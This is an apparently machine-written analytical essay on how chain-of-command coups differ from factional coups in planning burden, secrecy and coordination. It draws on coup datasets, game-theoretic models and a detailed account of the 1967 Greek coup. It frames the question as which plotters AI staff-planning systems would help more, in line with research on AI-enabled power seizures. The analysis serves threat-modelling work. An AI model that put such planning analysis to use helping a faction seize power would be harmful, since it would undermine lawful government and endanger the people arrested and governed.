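# Chain-of-command coups and factional coups: what each has to plan, and which AI planning would help more

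## What separates a chain-of-command coup from a factional coup?

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other people inside the state to remove the sitting government. Coups differ widely in who carries them out. In 1969 the three chiefs of Brazil's armed services moved against the ailing president, Artur da Costa e Silva, but left the military regime in place. The same year Muammar al-Gaddafi, a little-known Libyan army captain, and a group of fellow junior officers overthrew King Idris and ended the monarchy. Eschenauer-Engler (2023) compares the two cases in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* and objects that most statistical studies would treat them as the same kind of event.

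Brazil's coup was close to a pure chain-of-command coup, in which the lawful commanders of the forces order the seizure through normal military channels. Libya's was a factional coup because the officers acted without the authority of the top command. The distinction matters for planning because, on one view, commanders can reuse an emergency plan (one the state has already prepared for war, unrest, martial law or the loss of its leaders), whereas a faction must start from nothing. AI systems that do the work of military staff officers would then presumably help factions more, since factions have more of that work left to do. This argument depends on telling the two kinds of coup apart, and a fair number of real coups fall between them.

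### Coups and self-coups

Much recent research starts from the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which requires that a coup attempt be illegal and overt, come from the military or another elite within the state, and target the chief executive. Each condition excludes some events. Nepalese police who rose against their officers over poor rations committed a mutiny, not a coup attempt, because nobody challenged the prime minister. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 did not attempt a coup, because he broke no law. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, but this was not a coup because the army was foreign.

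Powell and Thyne's list also leaves out rumours and plots that nobody acted on, partly because governments have reasons to invent them. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

A self-coup is an illegal seizure of further power by a leader who already holds office. Powell and Thyne struck 52 such events from their list of candidates. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 between 1950 and 2022, and he reserves the word for sudden power grabs. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how a small group might use AI to seize power, defines "executive coup" more broadly in the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He includes the slow removal of checks on a leader, with Venezuela as his main example. The self-coup is the older meaning of "coup". According to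 *A Coup at the Capitol?* by Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used the word in 1639 for bold and lawless acts by princes rather than against them.

### Rank, authority and channels

An army's chain of command runs from a head of state or defence minister to the chief of the armed forces, then to the generals who command large formations, the colonels and majors who command regiments and battalions, and so on down to the lieutenant with a platoon of a few dozen soldiers. Each commander takes orders from the one above and gives orders to those below. A senior commander also has a planning staff, made up of officers who command no troops but work out where units should go, when, by what route and with what supplies. These officers write the orders and send them in the commander's name, and a battalion commander who receives one will normally obey it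 as if the general had given it in person.

Command authority is the recognised right to give orders that subordinate units will normally obey. An officer's rank does not reliably show whether they have it, and orders from someone who has it may not reach the troops.

The difference depends more on whether the plotters command the army than on their rank. Seyni Kountché was only a lieutenant colonel when he seized power in Niger in 1974, but he was also the army's chief of staff. Christophe Soglo, a colonel, commanded the entire 800-man army of Dahomey (now Benin) when he took power in 1963. In Egypt in 1952, the plotters included a general, Muhammad Naguib, but they had to arrest the army's leadership, which did not support them. Fiji in 1987 is harder to classify. Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka ranked third in an army of about 2,000 and staged his coup while the commander was visiting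 Australia.

Plotters can also have authority or command channels without having both. In August 1991, the Soviet Union's high-level officers all supported the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Beth Rabinowitz's book review *#Reviewing Seizing Power* in The Strategy Bridge. They had the authority, but the coup's leaders became almost certain that the troops would not obey and called off the attack on the parliament, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. In Berlin in July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and his fellow conspirators lacked the commander's authority but used his channels, sending out orders from the home army's headquarters although its commander, General Friedrich Fromm, refused to join them.

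A factional coup can also contain several short chains of command that each work normally but have no lawful authority joining them at the top. According to the case notes in Eschenauer-Engler, the Egyptian plotters of 1952 used an artillery unit and a battalion of ground forces that they themselves commanded. Orders inside those units may well have run as usual, and a private soldier may not have noticed anything irregular. The coup was factional because nobody with the right to command the whole army had ordered it.

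### How scholars sort coups

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh sorts coups into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Coups from the middle come from majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, the officers who run the fighting units. Coups from the bottom come from enlisted men, sergeants and officers up to the rank of captain. Singh assigns no level to 118 of his cases, a quarter of the total, because he could not identify the leaders or because officers from several levels acted together.

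Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, classify coups by whether the plotters belong to the political elite rather than by rank, because many armies have handed out high ranks so freely that a general may have no share in political power. Coups "from above" come from defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy or air force, and members of ruling juntas. All others are coups "from below", even if a general leads them.

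Classifying coups by the plotters' place in the elite rather than by their rank changes how many cases are counted. Albrecht and colleagues compared their coding with rank data that Erica De Bruin had collected, and found a general among the plotters in 49 of their coups from below and no general in 40 of their coups from above. Egypt had one of each. They count 1952 as a coup from below, despite General Naguib's involvement, because Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led it from outside the elite. When Nasser pushed Naguib aside in 1954, he was still a colonel, but they count that coup as one from above because he now sat in the junta.

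Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, return to rank, sorting 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 by whether their leaders were senior, mid-ranking or junior. They use the highest rank among the leaders who are active soldiers, so a retired or exiled general does not make a coup senior. Their chief refinement is to count colonels and lieutenant colonels as senior in armies that have no generals, which puts Kountché and Soglo in the top group. They reviewed 93 doubtful cases and moved 25 of them to a higher group. Among the 452 coups whose leaders they could identify, senior officers led 46 per cent, mid-ranking officers 33 per cent, junior officers 14 per cent and civilians 8 per cent.

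Eschenauer-Engler explains that the dataset defines a leader as someone who visibly heads the action during the attempt, for instance by announcing the takeover or leading troops. The coding deliberately ignores the phase in which plotters draft their plans, so it would not record an officer who wrote the whole plan but stayed at his desk.

None of these schemes measures command authority directly. The list of elite posts that Albrecht and colleagues use probably comes closest, since a chief of staff or the head of a service normally has a command, though a junta member may not. None of the three published codings records how orders reached the units. Using "coups from the top" as a stand-in for chain-of-command coups is therefore an approximation, and it will be least accurate for generals who plot without other generals' knowledge.

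Two awkward cases show how much rides on the choice. Suppose that a colonel on a planning staff sends out orders for a seizure in the name of his general, the head of the army. If the general agreed, the colonel did what staff officers always do, and this is a chain-of-command coup. If the general knew nothing, refused or sat under arrest, it is a factional coup that borrows his authority. The datasets cannot see that difference unless it shows in public:

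- Singh's levels would put the coup in the middle if the colonel is the real leader and at the top if the general is. If both lead, it might get no level at all.
- Albrecht and colleagues would call it a coup from below, unless the general leads it or the colonel himself holds an elite post.
- Eschenauer-Engler and Herre would record a mid-ranking coup if the general stays out of sight and a senior one if he visibly takes charge. They say openly that they cannot code hidden support.

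A coup can change type while it is under way. In Greece in 1967, mid-ranking officers used a state plan and then won over the army chief.

A president might order the army to close parliament, as President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte of France did in December 1851. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup, because nobody is trying to unseat the chief executive. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, who build on the same list, would also exclude it, as would Albrecht and colleagues, who require that officers try to replace the incumbent. Singh has been less strict in practice. He made Ghana's self-coup of 1975 one of his main case studies, though Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge, thinks this was a mistake. By that precedent, the president's order would be a coup from the top. A 2013 definition by Nardulli and co-authors, which Powell and colleagues reprint, would also include the case because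 it covers the displacement of a single branch of government.

A sitting president's seizure of power is best called a self-coup and left out of the counts. But it resembles a chain-of-command coup in how it is carried out, because the president is often the army's lawful commander and the order goes down the usual chain of command.

### Why authority matters: coups as coordination problems

In most coups, most of the army belongs neither to the plot nor to the government's inner circle. Singh's theory is about how those officers choose a side. As Orbach summarises the argument, officers on both sides avoid heavy fighting because they want to govern the country without ruining it, and most of those Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They considered their own interests and their soldiers' lives, and joined the side that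 seemed likely to win. Singh rejects both an older approach, represented by Edward Luttwak's work, that treats a coup as a small battle won by the more competent side, and another that treats it as a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side.

That makes a coup a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Singh models it with the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in game theory. In a version with invented numbers, two commanders, A and B, must each back the coup or the government without knowing what the other will do. A mildly prefers the coup and B mildly prefers the government, but both dread ending up on opposite sides, since that means shooting at each other.

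| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A backs the government** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

There are two stable outcomes. If both back the coup, B would rather be in the other corner of the table, but if he switches alone he drops from 2 to 0, so he stays. If both back the government, A stays for the same reason. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each commander in effect tosses a weighted coin, but any small shift in expectations tips the pair out of it.)

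Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability B assigns to A backing the coup. Backing the coup is then worth 2*q* to B, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *q*). So B will back the coup if *q* exceeds 3/5, even though he prefers the government. The same calculation for A gives a threshold of 2/5.

If A has the same preferences as B, each commander gets 2 when both back the coup and 3 when both back the government. Both thresholds are then 3/5, and there are still two stable outcomes. A coup that neither commander wants can hold because each believes the other has accepted it. Davidson likewise concludes in the AXRP interview that a minority can get an army to go along with a coup when most of the army would have preferred the old government, as long as the majority never finds out that it is a majority.

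Command authority affects the outcome through *q*. When the head of the army gives both commanders an order through the usual channels, each knows that the other has received it, and each has seen the other obey such orders for years. A captain's proclamation has no such history behind it, so his group has to create the expectation of victory by other means, largely by persuading officers that the matter is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". This difference is Singh's explanation for why coups from the top succeed more often. A more recent model by Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, also treats a coup as coordination among elites but drops the assumption that the players count equally. In that model, a participant's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and sheer numbers add nothing.

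Orbach, a critic of Singh's theory, points out that Singh's data start only in 1950 and that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. He also describes cases that fit the theory badly. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel junior officers had some sympathy among the generals, and undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, after which nobody who mattered could support it. In Germany in 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, whatever the plotters claimed about their support. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station but still lost, because the president reached the public by telephone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own book, Ghana in 1967, where mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters when,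 by Singh's account, the plotters had nearly won the contest over information.

The game can account for some of this if B gets *x*, instead of 0, when he stands by the government alone. As long as *x* is below 2, nothing important changes. Above 2, B does better with the government whatever A does, and A can work this out, so the outcome in which both back the coup is no longer stable. An officer who would sooner fight than defy his emperor has a high *x*, and an army full of such officers has no coordination problem to exploit. Loyalty and ideology therefore determine whether officers are playing Singh's game, and if they are, expectations determine how it ends. The Tokyo case doesn't show whether loyalty and ideology mattered more than expectations, because the emperor's order reminded each officer of his duty and also revealed what all the others were about to do.

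## What planning does each kind of coup require?

The planning burden is the design work, information and coordination that plotters must supply themselves before they can act. Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, goes through this work step by step. The Kirkus Reviews notice, *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak*, highlights four kinds: infiltration, recruitment, the deployment of forces and planning for the period after the seizure. Orbach's summary of the same book emphasizes secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill. Singh's rival account treats communications as a separate task because, according to a review on the website Good Authority, he thinks plotters win by convincing others that they will win.

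Together, these accounts describe roughly seven kinds of work: choosing objectives, matching units to tasks, giving troops a reason to move, communicating, concealing the plot, preparing for failure and governing afterwards. Commanders and factions must do all seven, but they start from very different positions.

### The seven kinds of work

Choosing objectives means deciding which people and institutions the plotters must control before everyone else treats the government as finished. The head of an army has usually sat in the meetings where ministers discuss the state's defence, so he already knows much of this, often including how the government intends to respond to a coup. A group of majors has to work it out from lower positions, where they see less. Neither will find a fixed method in the literature. According to Kirkus Reviews, Luttwak lays down no rigid rules and keeps pointing to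 circumstances that call for something different. His preconditions for an effective coup (economic backwardness, politics confined to a few, a centralised government, substantial freedom from foreign control) are features of the country that no planner can supply.

Matching units to tasks is ordinary staff work. Somebody has to know which unit is close enough, strong enough and free. A commander can ask his staff, who keep that information up to date for other purposes. A faction tends to work backwards, starting from the few units its members happen to lead and looking for a plan those units could carry out. Governments make this harder for both kinds of plotter through counterbalancing, which usually means keeping armed bodies, such as a presidential guard, outside the army's chain of command. An army chief may have no more authority over such a guard than a captain has. Albrecht and Eibl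 (2018) describe counterbalancing as a strategy for raising the barriers to plotters' coordination.

The two kinds of coup probably differ most in how they give troops a reason to move. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that military coups most often come from very senior officers because they already have the authority to direct one. A commander's troops move because they are ordered to. A faction has to find officers who will agree to break the law, or rely on whatever lawful authority its members hold over their own soldiers. Albrecht and colleagues credit elite officers with "superior capacities to coordinate" and, following Singh, say that low-ranking officers lack the "soft power" to make a coup look settled.

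Plotters have to send instructions to participants and tell the rest of the army and the country who is now in charge. A commander can send instructions through a headquarters whose messages the recipients recognise, whereas a faction has only its own private arrangements. How well the announcement works depends partly on its wording. Rabinowitz reports in The Strategy Bridge that Singh thinks Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela had widespread support and failed because the plotters' message was garbled. But Rabinowitz doubts that the message comes first, because plotters may be able to put out a convincing one, or reach a microphone at all, only where soldiers or the public already regard the regime as illegitimate. Orbach adds that in a modern country neither side can silence the other, so both have to compete to be believed.

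A commander can also plan for failure more easily than junior officers can. If he has second thoughts early enough, he may be able to call the troop movement an exercise and send everyone home. Junior officers who have taken their men out without orders have already done something their superiors can see and punish. Planning for failure may not help much after that point, because, as Orbach notes, once one side gains the advantage, the other usually surrenders or flees.

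Davidson treats much of governing after a coup as detail once everyone accepts the new rulers, since what remains is to settle which bodies answer to whom. He is much more concerned about gaining that acceptance. In the AXRP interview he points out that other parts of the state and important businesses may refuse to cooperate, and he mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power amid widespread discontent. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, says that the vast majority of the literature on military coups largely ignores civil society and civil resistance. Kirkus Reviews' summary of Luttwak gives some support to this, since its four kinds of work include recruitment but do not separately list keeping civil servants in their jobs. By contrast, the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't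 a Bug — It's a Feature* treats civilian backing as central.

Concealment affects the other six tasks, because anyone who helps with them may have to be told about the coup. The table compares the head of the armed forces with a faction that has no member in the top command.

| Kind of work | What a commander has by virtue of office | What a faction must create | What neither can get from a document |
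|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives | Knowledge of how the state works and how it means to defend itself | Its own picture of both, from partial information | Certainty about what will convince other officers |
| Matching units to tasks | Current information on the army's units, and a staff to use it | A plan that fits the few units its members lead | Control over forces that answer to somebody else |
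| Giving troops a reason to move | The right to order them out | Agreement among officers, or a pretext for soldiers who do not know | Willingness to carry on once the purpose is plain |
| Communications | A headquarters whose messages recipients recognise | Private channels, and a claim to speak for the army | An audience that believes the message |
| Concealment | Ordinary reasons for meetings, planning and movement | Some cover for each of these | The silence of those who know |
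| Provision for failure | A chance to pass the movement off as routine, if he stops early | A way out for members who have visibly broken ranks | Mercy from the winners |
| Government afterwards | Working relations with ministers and officials | Allies who can run ministries | Cooperation from officials, businesses and the public |

### Design work, and what a plan presupposes

A better planner would improve only some of these entries. A planner can do, check and correct design work on paper, such as working out whether two tasks call for the same battalion, whether a unit can arrive in time, and what happens to the rest of the plan if one group is late. More skill, more hours or better information will improve this work, and software might take it over. Authority, consent and secrecy are different because a plan takes them as given. A planner can schedule the third battalion to move at dawn,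 for example, but whether it moves depends on what its colonel thinks of the person who signed the order.

A head of the army with a mediocre plan is much closer to being able to act than an outsider with a perfect plan and no troops. The outsider has all of the design work, but he cannot order anyone to do anything, nobody has agreed to follow him, and the fact that the plan reached him suggests it has not been kept secret.

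Generals still need their soldiers' consent, though. Blessing-Miles Tendi argues that the generals' 2017 coup in Zimbabwe succeeded because soldiers who had fought in the independence war believed in its stated ideal. An order gets troops out of barracks more reliably than it keeps them deployed through a crisis, and no document can give soldiers a belief they don't hold.

Much of the disagreement between Luttwak and Singh is about how much a coup's design matters. If Luttwak is right, a brilliant planner could make up for some of a faction's lack of rank. If Singh is right, a plan helps mainly by making success look certain, and a general's signature may do that with much less effort. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) separates how desirable a coup looks from how feasible it is, and in its model some regimes fall only if enough people take part. Good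 design might well lower the number needed, but the coup would still fail without that many participants.

Design is not completely separate from the rest. A plan that uses fewer units needs the consent of fewer officers. A sound plan can also help to recruit an officer who wants to know whether it is any good, although the plotters have to reveal some of it to him, which makes the plot less secret. A better planner can therefore ease the shortage of consent a little, but he cannot give a major the chief of staff's authority.

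### Why an emergency plan is more than a text

An emergency plan saves a commander design work, because staff officers have already worked out which units go where, and they did it during office hours, with full information and no fear of arrest. With the text alone, he would still face most of the problems in the last column of the table. But a plan that an army has actually adopted also brings habits that ease some of them.

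When units have rehearsed a plan, a battalion commander knows his own part and has seen his neighbours do theirs. Out of habit, he expects them to be in position and knows that they expect the same of him. This partly solves the coordination problem before anyone notices it. A new plan doesn't create these expectations at first, however clever it is.

A chain-of-command coup can also use orders that officers already recognise. An emergency plan normally lays down who may put it into effect and how the instruction will arrive. An officer who receives that instruction asks whether it is genuine, and he might not ask whether it is wise. Deciding whether an order is genuine is much easier than deciding whether to help overthrow the government, which is what a faction has to ask him to do.

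The plan also gives officers an innocent explanation for studying maps of the capital or moving troops towards it: they can say they are preparing for unrest, as the state has told them to. A disputed episode in India shows how much such an explanation can cover. In 2012 the press reported that the government was uneasy about army units moving to New Delhi, and the army issued outraged denials. A retired lieutenant general, Harcharanjit Singh Panag, then suggested that the army chief had arranged the move to make ministers fear a coup if they tried to sack him. This was Panag's interpretation, and he described a show of force rather than an attempt to seize power.

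Panag's account explains how such a move could work, whether or not one took place. According to the report in Business Standard, the move was a legitimate training activity, so its planners could credibly deny any bad intent, and only a handful of people needed to know more because the units had only innocuous training orders. In the fuller version published by Shukla (2012), Panag calls this a "Cover Plan" and says that the troops in such a demonstration do not know its real aim, although senior commanders do.

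A state's emergency plan is meant to protect the government, so it is unlikely to cover removing the head of state, announcing new rulers or choosing a cabinet. A commander who uses the plan for a coup may have little else to design, but he has to add those parts himself, and they are the parts with no innocent explanation.

A faction that obtains the same document gains the design and perhaps some useful knowledge of what other units will do. It is less clear whether the faction can also use the rehearsed roles, the recognised orders and the excuse. Factions can also draw on earlier coups. Esen, in *Civil Military Relations in Turkey*, quotes Singh's remark that the junior officers' coup of 1960 "provided a template for other coup makers to follow". Such a precedent offers ideas about design but no authority to command troops.

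### What each extra planner costs

Design work takes people, and in a faction they generally have to know what it is for. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a way to estimate the risk of exposure this creates. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether thousands of scientists could keep a hoax secret. In his model, one leak from any insider, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the whole scheme.

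Let *p* be the chance that any one person exposes the plot, and *N* the number of people who know about it. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If they behave independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. (Grimes uses this expression as a yearly rate, which makes the risk grow with time as well. The version here treats *p* as covering the whole life of the plot.)

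If each person in the secret has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot (*p* = 0.02), the chance of exposure is about 18 per cent with 10 people, 64 per cent with 50, and 98 per cent with 200. Exposure becomes more likely than not once 35 people know.

Each extra person multiplies the chance of staying hidden by 0.98, so ten extra planners cut that chance by about 18 per cent of its previous value, whatever the size of the group. In percentage points, a small plot loses more. Going from 10 people to 20 raises the chance of exposure from 18 to 33 per cent, while going from 50 to 60 raises it only from 64 to 70, because a group of 50 is already likely to be exposed.

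The 2 per cent is only illustrative. Grimes derived exposure rates from three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI. The rates range from about 4 to about 250 in a million per person per year. At the highest rate, 200 people would face only about a 5 per cent chance of exposure over a year. But he chose assumptions that made exposure look less likely, such as counting all 30,000 National Security Agency staff as having known the secret, so the true rates were presumably higher. Also, none of the three secrets was a coup plot. A soldier who hears of one has stronger reasons to talk, because he may hang with the others if it fails, but also stronger reasons to be afraid of talking.

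Coup data cannot easily supply a better figure. Ben Hammou (2025) points out in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that Western news media are especially unlikely to give priority to failed coups, plots and rumours, and that even regional sources may miss them. A plot that stays secret and then lapses may leave no trace. Even a plot that is discovered can be missing from a list of coup attempts. In September 2024, according to the Baker Institute, the authorities in Benin detained a former sports minister and a businessman for allegedly plotting against the president, but the alleged plot never became an attempt. Calculating a leak rate would require knowing how many people knew of each plot, including the plots that no outsider ever heard of.

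If fifty people each have a 2 per cent chance of talking, and those chances are independent, the chance of exposure is 64 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if all fifty would talk in the same circumstances, to 100 per cent, if each would talk in different circumstances and those circumstances together covered every case. Plotters are often friends, classmates or members of one regiment, which makes them more likely to behave alike and should lower the figure. On the other hand, one arrest can lead to many others, and one nervous member can frighten the rest. Grimes acknowledges that his model leaves out such interactions.

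*p* is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. Plotters presumably approach the people they trust most first, so the fortieth recruit may well be riskier than the fourth, and the danger would then rise faster as the plot grows than the formula suggests. *N* should also include people who hear the proposal and refuse, and they may be the riskiest of all. The model understates the danger by leaving out discovery from outside, by an informer's handler or a telephone tap. It also assumes that any leak is fatal, which overstates the danger, because a government that hears rumours every month may ignore the one that is true.

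*N* still matters despite all these objections. Grimes concludes that secrets last mainly because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet, and he counts only those who know enough about the deception. This is why command authority is so valuable to a plotter. Suppose a seizure needs ten battalions. A faction has to win over most of the ten battalion commanders, and probably some of the deputies and planners, so it may end up telling thirty people. The head of the army can send ten orders that look routine and confide in five colleagues. If each person who knows has the same invented 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance of exposure is about 45 per cent for the faction and 10 per cent for the commander, although the same number of soldiers take part.

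The two kinds of coup differ in degree in their risk of exposure. A major who belongs to a faction can keep his own battalion uninformed, just as a general can with an army, so a faction's risk depends less on how many soldiers it uses than on how many separate commands it has to join together. A chain-of-command coup is also at risk from the commander's peers, since the other service chiefs may have to know about it and could warn the minister.

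A commander who hides a coup's purpose from his soldiers only delays the moment when he needs their consent. They can still withhold it once they see what they are doing, and the government can still appeal to them at that point. A faction that has persuaded thirty officers in advance runs a much greater risk of arrest, but if it reaches the day of the coup, it probably has a better idea of who will follow.

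## Can a faction use the state's own emergency plan?

In Berlin in July 1944 and in Athens in April 1967, officers without the top command's authority activated an emergency plan that the state had prepared for its own protection. The German attempt collapsed within a day, and a firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night. The Greek officers and their successors ruled for seven years. Some members of each group had official access to the plan through their staff posts, so neither group had to design a seizure of power from scratch.

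### Greece: one plan and two plots

Greece in 1967 was a monarchy whose young king, Constantine II, thought the crown should control the army, not the elected government. When Prime Minister Georgios Papandreou tried to take over the defence ministry himself in July 1965, the King refused and Papandreou resigned. *Military Dictatorship in Greece (1967-1974)* (Munn, 1980) counts six governments in the next twenty-one months. The next election was due on 28 May 1967. *Were the Eagle and the Phoenix Birds of a Feather?* (Klarevas, 2004) reports that a CIA poll predicted an even bigger victory for Papandreou than in 1964, when his party won 53 per cent of the vote. Right-wing officers saw that as close to a communist takeover, mostly because of Papandreou's son Andreas, who looked likely to succeed him.

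The army's leaders meant to prevent it. According to Kallivretakis (2018), in *The King, the Junta and the “Impartial Broker”*, Lieutenant General Grigorios Spandidakis, the army chief of staff, was preparing a military takeover under royal auspices. If he had carried it out, it would have been a chain-of-command coup. In a telegram of 24 March 1967, which Klarevas quotes, the American embassy passed on an informant's report that Spandidakis had "recently acted to prepare for implementation of Ierax (Hawk) 2", supposedly a plan for military control of the country.

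A second group had been meeting in private since late 1963. An American intelligence report of December 1966, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume XVI, Cyprus; Greece; Turkey*, names seven of its leaders, all lieutenant colonels, including Georgios Papadopoulos. (The informant thought there were one or two more, including a general whose name he did not know.) They had met on 13 December at the home of one member, Ioannis Ladas, and talked about politics, but decided nothing about a dictatorship or who should lead them. Some suspected another of the seven of informing on them to the deputy head of the Greek intelligence service.

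By April the group was well placed. Munn lists Papadopoulos as deputy director of the operations branch of the army general staff and Nikolaos Makarezos as head of a section in the intelligence service, while Brigadier General Stylianos Pattakos commanded the tanks around Athens. They owed their position partly to Spandidakis. After he took office in October 1965, a large network of officers from a secret right-wing society and its offshoot received promotions and transfers to Athens. Kourniakti (2018) explains in *The Classical Asset*, drawing on Kallivretakis, that Spandidakis wanted to compensate old comrades and to surround himself with men who would help when the King decided on a dictatorship. He badly overestimated their loyalty, because he came from the older society and the offshoot's members had pledged in 1957 to overthrow the establishment.

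The sources disagree on whether Ierax 2 was the generals' plan and Prometheus, the name that became famous after the coup, was a separate plan that the colonels used. Klarevas mentions both names without connecting them. In Munn's account, Ierax was the code name of the colonels' coup, which put a plan called Prometheus II into operation. Kourniakti says there was only one plan, originally called Ierax II. In this account, Spandidakis assigned Papadopoulos and Makarezos in late February 1967 to turn it into a plan for a coup, and the army revised it in March and renamed it Prometheus.

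The one-plan account is probably right, although part of the evidence for this commission is a memoir that Makarezos published in 2005. A Greek court had convicted him over the coup, so he had an obvious motive for saying that his superiors thought of it first. But the American telegram of 24 March, which comes from a quite different source, also reports that Spandidakis was making preparations that month. Kallivretakis, too, writes that members of Papadopoulos's group helped prepare the generals' plans.

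If it is, the colonels' planning burden was very small. The head of the army had asked for the plan, and two of the plotters had done the staff work as part of their normal jobs. Papadopoulos also had experience of this sort of task. Kourniakti reports that in 1961 his superiors at the intelligence service commissioned him to draft and lead Operation Pericles, which used fraud and intimidation to influence that year's election.

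### How far was Prometheus a NATO plan?

John Maury, the CIA's station chief in Athens at the time, later described Prometheus as a NATO contingency plan for "military control in the event of war or revolution". Close, in *Military dictatorship 1967-1974*, calls it "the NATO plan". Munn gives it a narrower purpose, the rapid arrest of communist leaders and other security suspects if war broke out with a communist country. Kourniakti describes it as a contingency plan of the Greek military.

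Robert Keeley, a political officer at the American embassy in 1967, objected to calling Prometheus a NATO plan when Klarevas interviewed him in 1988. He accepted that the plan existed, but said that a civilian Greek government would have carried it out, using soldiers for jobs such as rounding up communists. He said it did not include arresting the prime minister, and he found the idea of a NATO plan to take over the Greek government inconceivable. People may have attached NATO's name to a national plan for keeping order at home during a war because Greece belonged to the alliance, and any war with its communist neighbours would presumably have been a NATO war. This is a guess, but Keeley's description of the plan's contents matters more here because it shows what the plotters had to add, including the prime minister's arrest.

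Andreas Papandreou wrote in a memoir that the plan had originally dealt with communists inside Greece during an attack from the north, and that somebody revised it shortly before the coup to cover a purely internal crisis. The timing and direction of that change fit Kourniakti's account quite well. Papandreou added that a group of American colonels was said to have made the revision, but admitted that nobody had proved it. Klarevas, who worked through the declassified American documents and a collection of diplomats' oral histories, says that no proof has ever surfaced. If Kourniakti is right about the commission, American revisers would have had little left to do.

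The trials that followed the dictatorship's fall in 1974 do not establish who rewrote the plan. According to the historian C. M. Woodhouse, Papadopoulos testified at his own trial that the CIA had never trained or employed him and that he knew the United States "only from TV and the cinema". Other sworn testimony, which Klarevas also cites, alleged that the CIA paid him a personal stipend. Even if he took the money, that would not show who did the rewriting.

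It is therefore unclear how much the text changed in March 1967, but the coup differed from an ordinary security plan in at least two ways. It targeted ministers and generals as well as communists, and no government backed it. The arrest list, which was the section the colonels could reuse most directly, was also poor. Munn says that it was several years old and that the plotters had updated it in a hurry. Soldiers detained many people who were no threat to the coup and missed others who might have been.

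### The night of 20–21 April 1967

On the evening of 20 April, Keeley finished drafting a memorandum that he never delivered to his superiors at the embassy. In it, he predicted that the generals would stage their coup well before the election on 28 May.

The operation began at about two in the morning. Pattakos supplied the tanks, and by sunrise the army held the radio stations, communication centres and airfields in Athens. Small units went from house to house with the arrest lists. Kallivretakis counts 68 prominent people arrested that night, including the prime minister, Panayotis Kanellopoulos, both Papandreous and several high-ranking officers. That night and in the following days, the army and police arrested another 8,270 people across the country, and the regime later deported 6,118 of them to a prison camp on the island of Yaros.

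Spandidakis was one of the first people the plotters seized. The coup had surprised him, and they initially replaced him with another general, Odysseas Angelis. But Spandidakis soon agreed to help them, probably because their operation was very close to the one he had been planning and he would otherwise have been imprisoned.

It is less clear who gave the order that activated Prometheus, and when:

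- Close says that the conspirators won Spandidakis over in the early hours and that he then gave the orders himself.
- Munn says that the plan needed a high-ranking name on the orders and that the "last minute recruitment" of Spandidakis supplied one. Elsewhere he has officers obeying orders that originated with Papadopoulos. Papadopoulos was the man responsible for passing on the order for any coup by the older secret society, so those who heard from him assumed that the society was behind it.
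- Kourniakti writes that the subordinates carried out the plan of their own accord while the generals were still deliberating.

These versions are consistent if the coup had two steps. Units in Athens, many of them under the plotters' direct control, would have moved first on orders from Papadopoulos and Pattakos, and Spandidakis would then have extended the operation to the rest of the army. If soldiers were already out arresting Spandidakis, someone else must have given the first orders. Munn's "last minute" might instead mean that Spandidakis joined shortly before the tanks moved, but that is hard to reconcile with his arrest.

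Spandidakis helped the coup most by keeping the troops in the north from opposing it. III Corps, which was based there, was the most powerful formation in the Greek army and could in theory have marched on Athens. Its acting commander that night was a brigadier, Orestis Vidalis. Spandidakis used his authority as army chief to persuade Vidalis that the King had approved the coup, and III Corps stayed where it was.

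The King had approved nothing. At about a quarter past four the American defence attaché reached him at Tatoi, his country palace. Constantine said that he had no idea what was going on, that troops were heading his way, and that he wanted Washington to send its army. At six the radio announced that he had suspended much of the constitution by royal decree. Kallivretakis records that the King had not signed the decree and told the plotters so in person. In an interview on 1 May, which Munn cites, Makarezos admitted that the plotters had acted without the King's knowledge.

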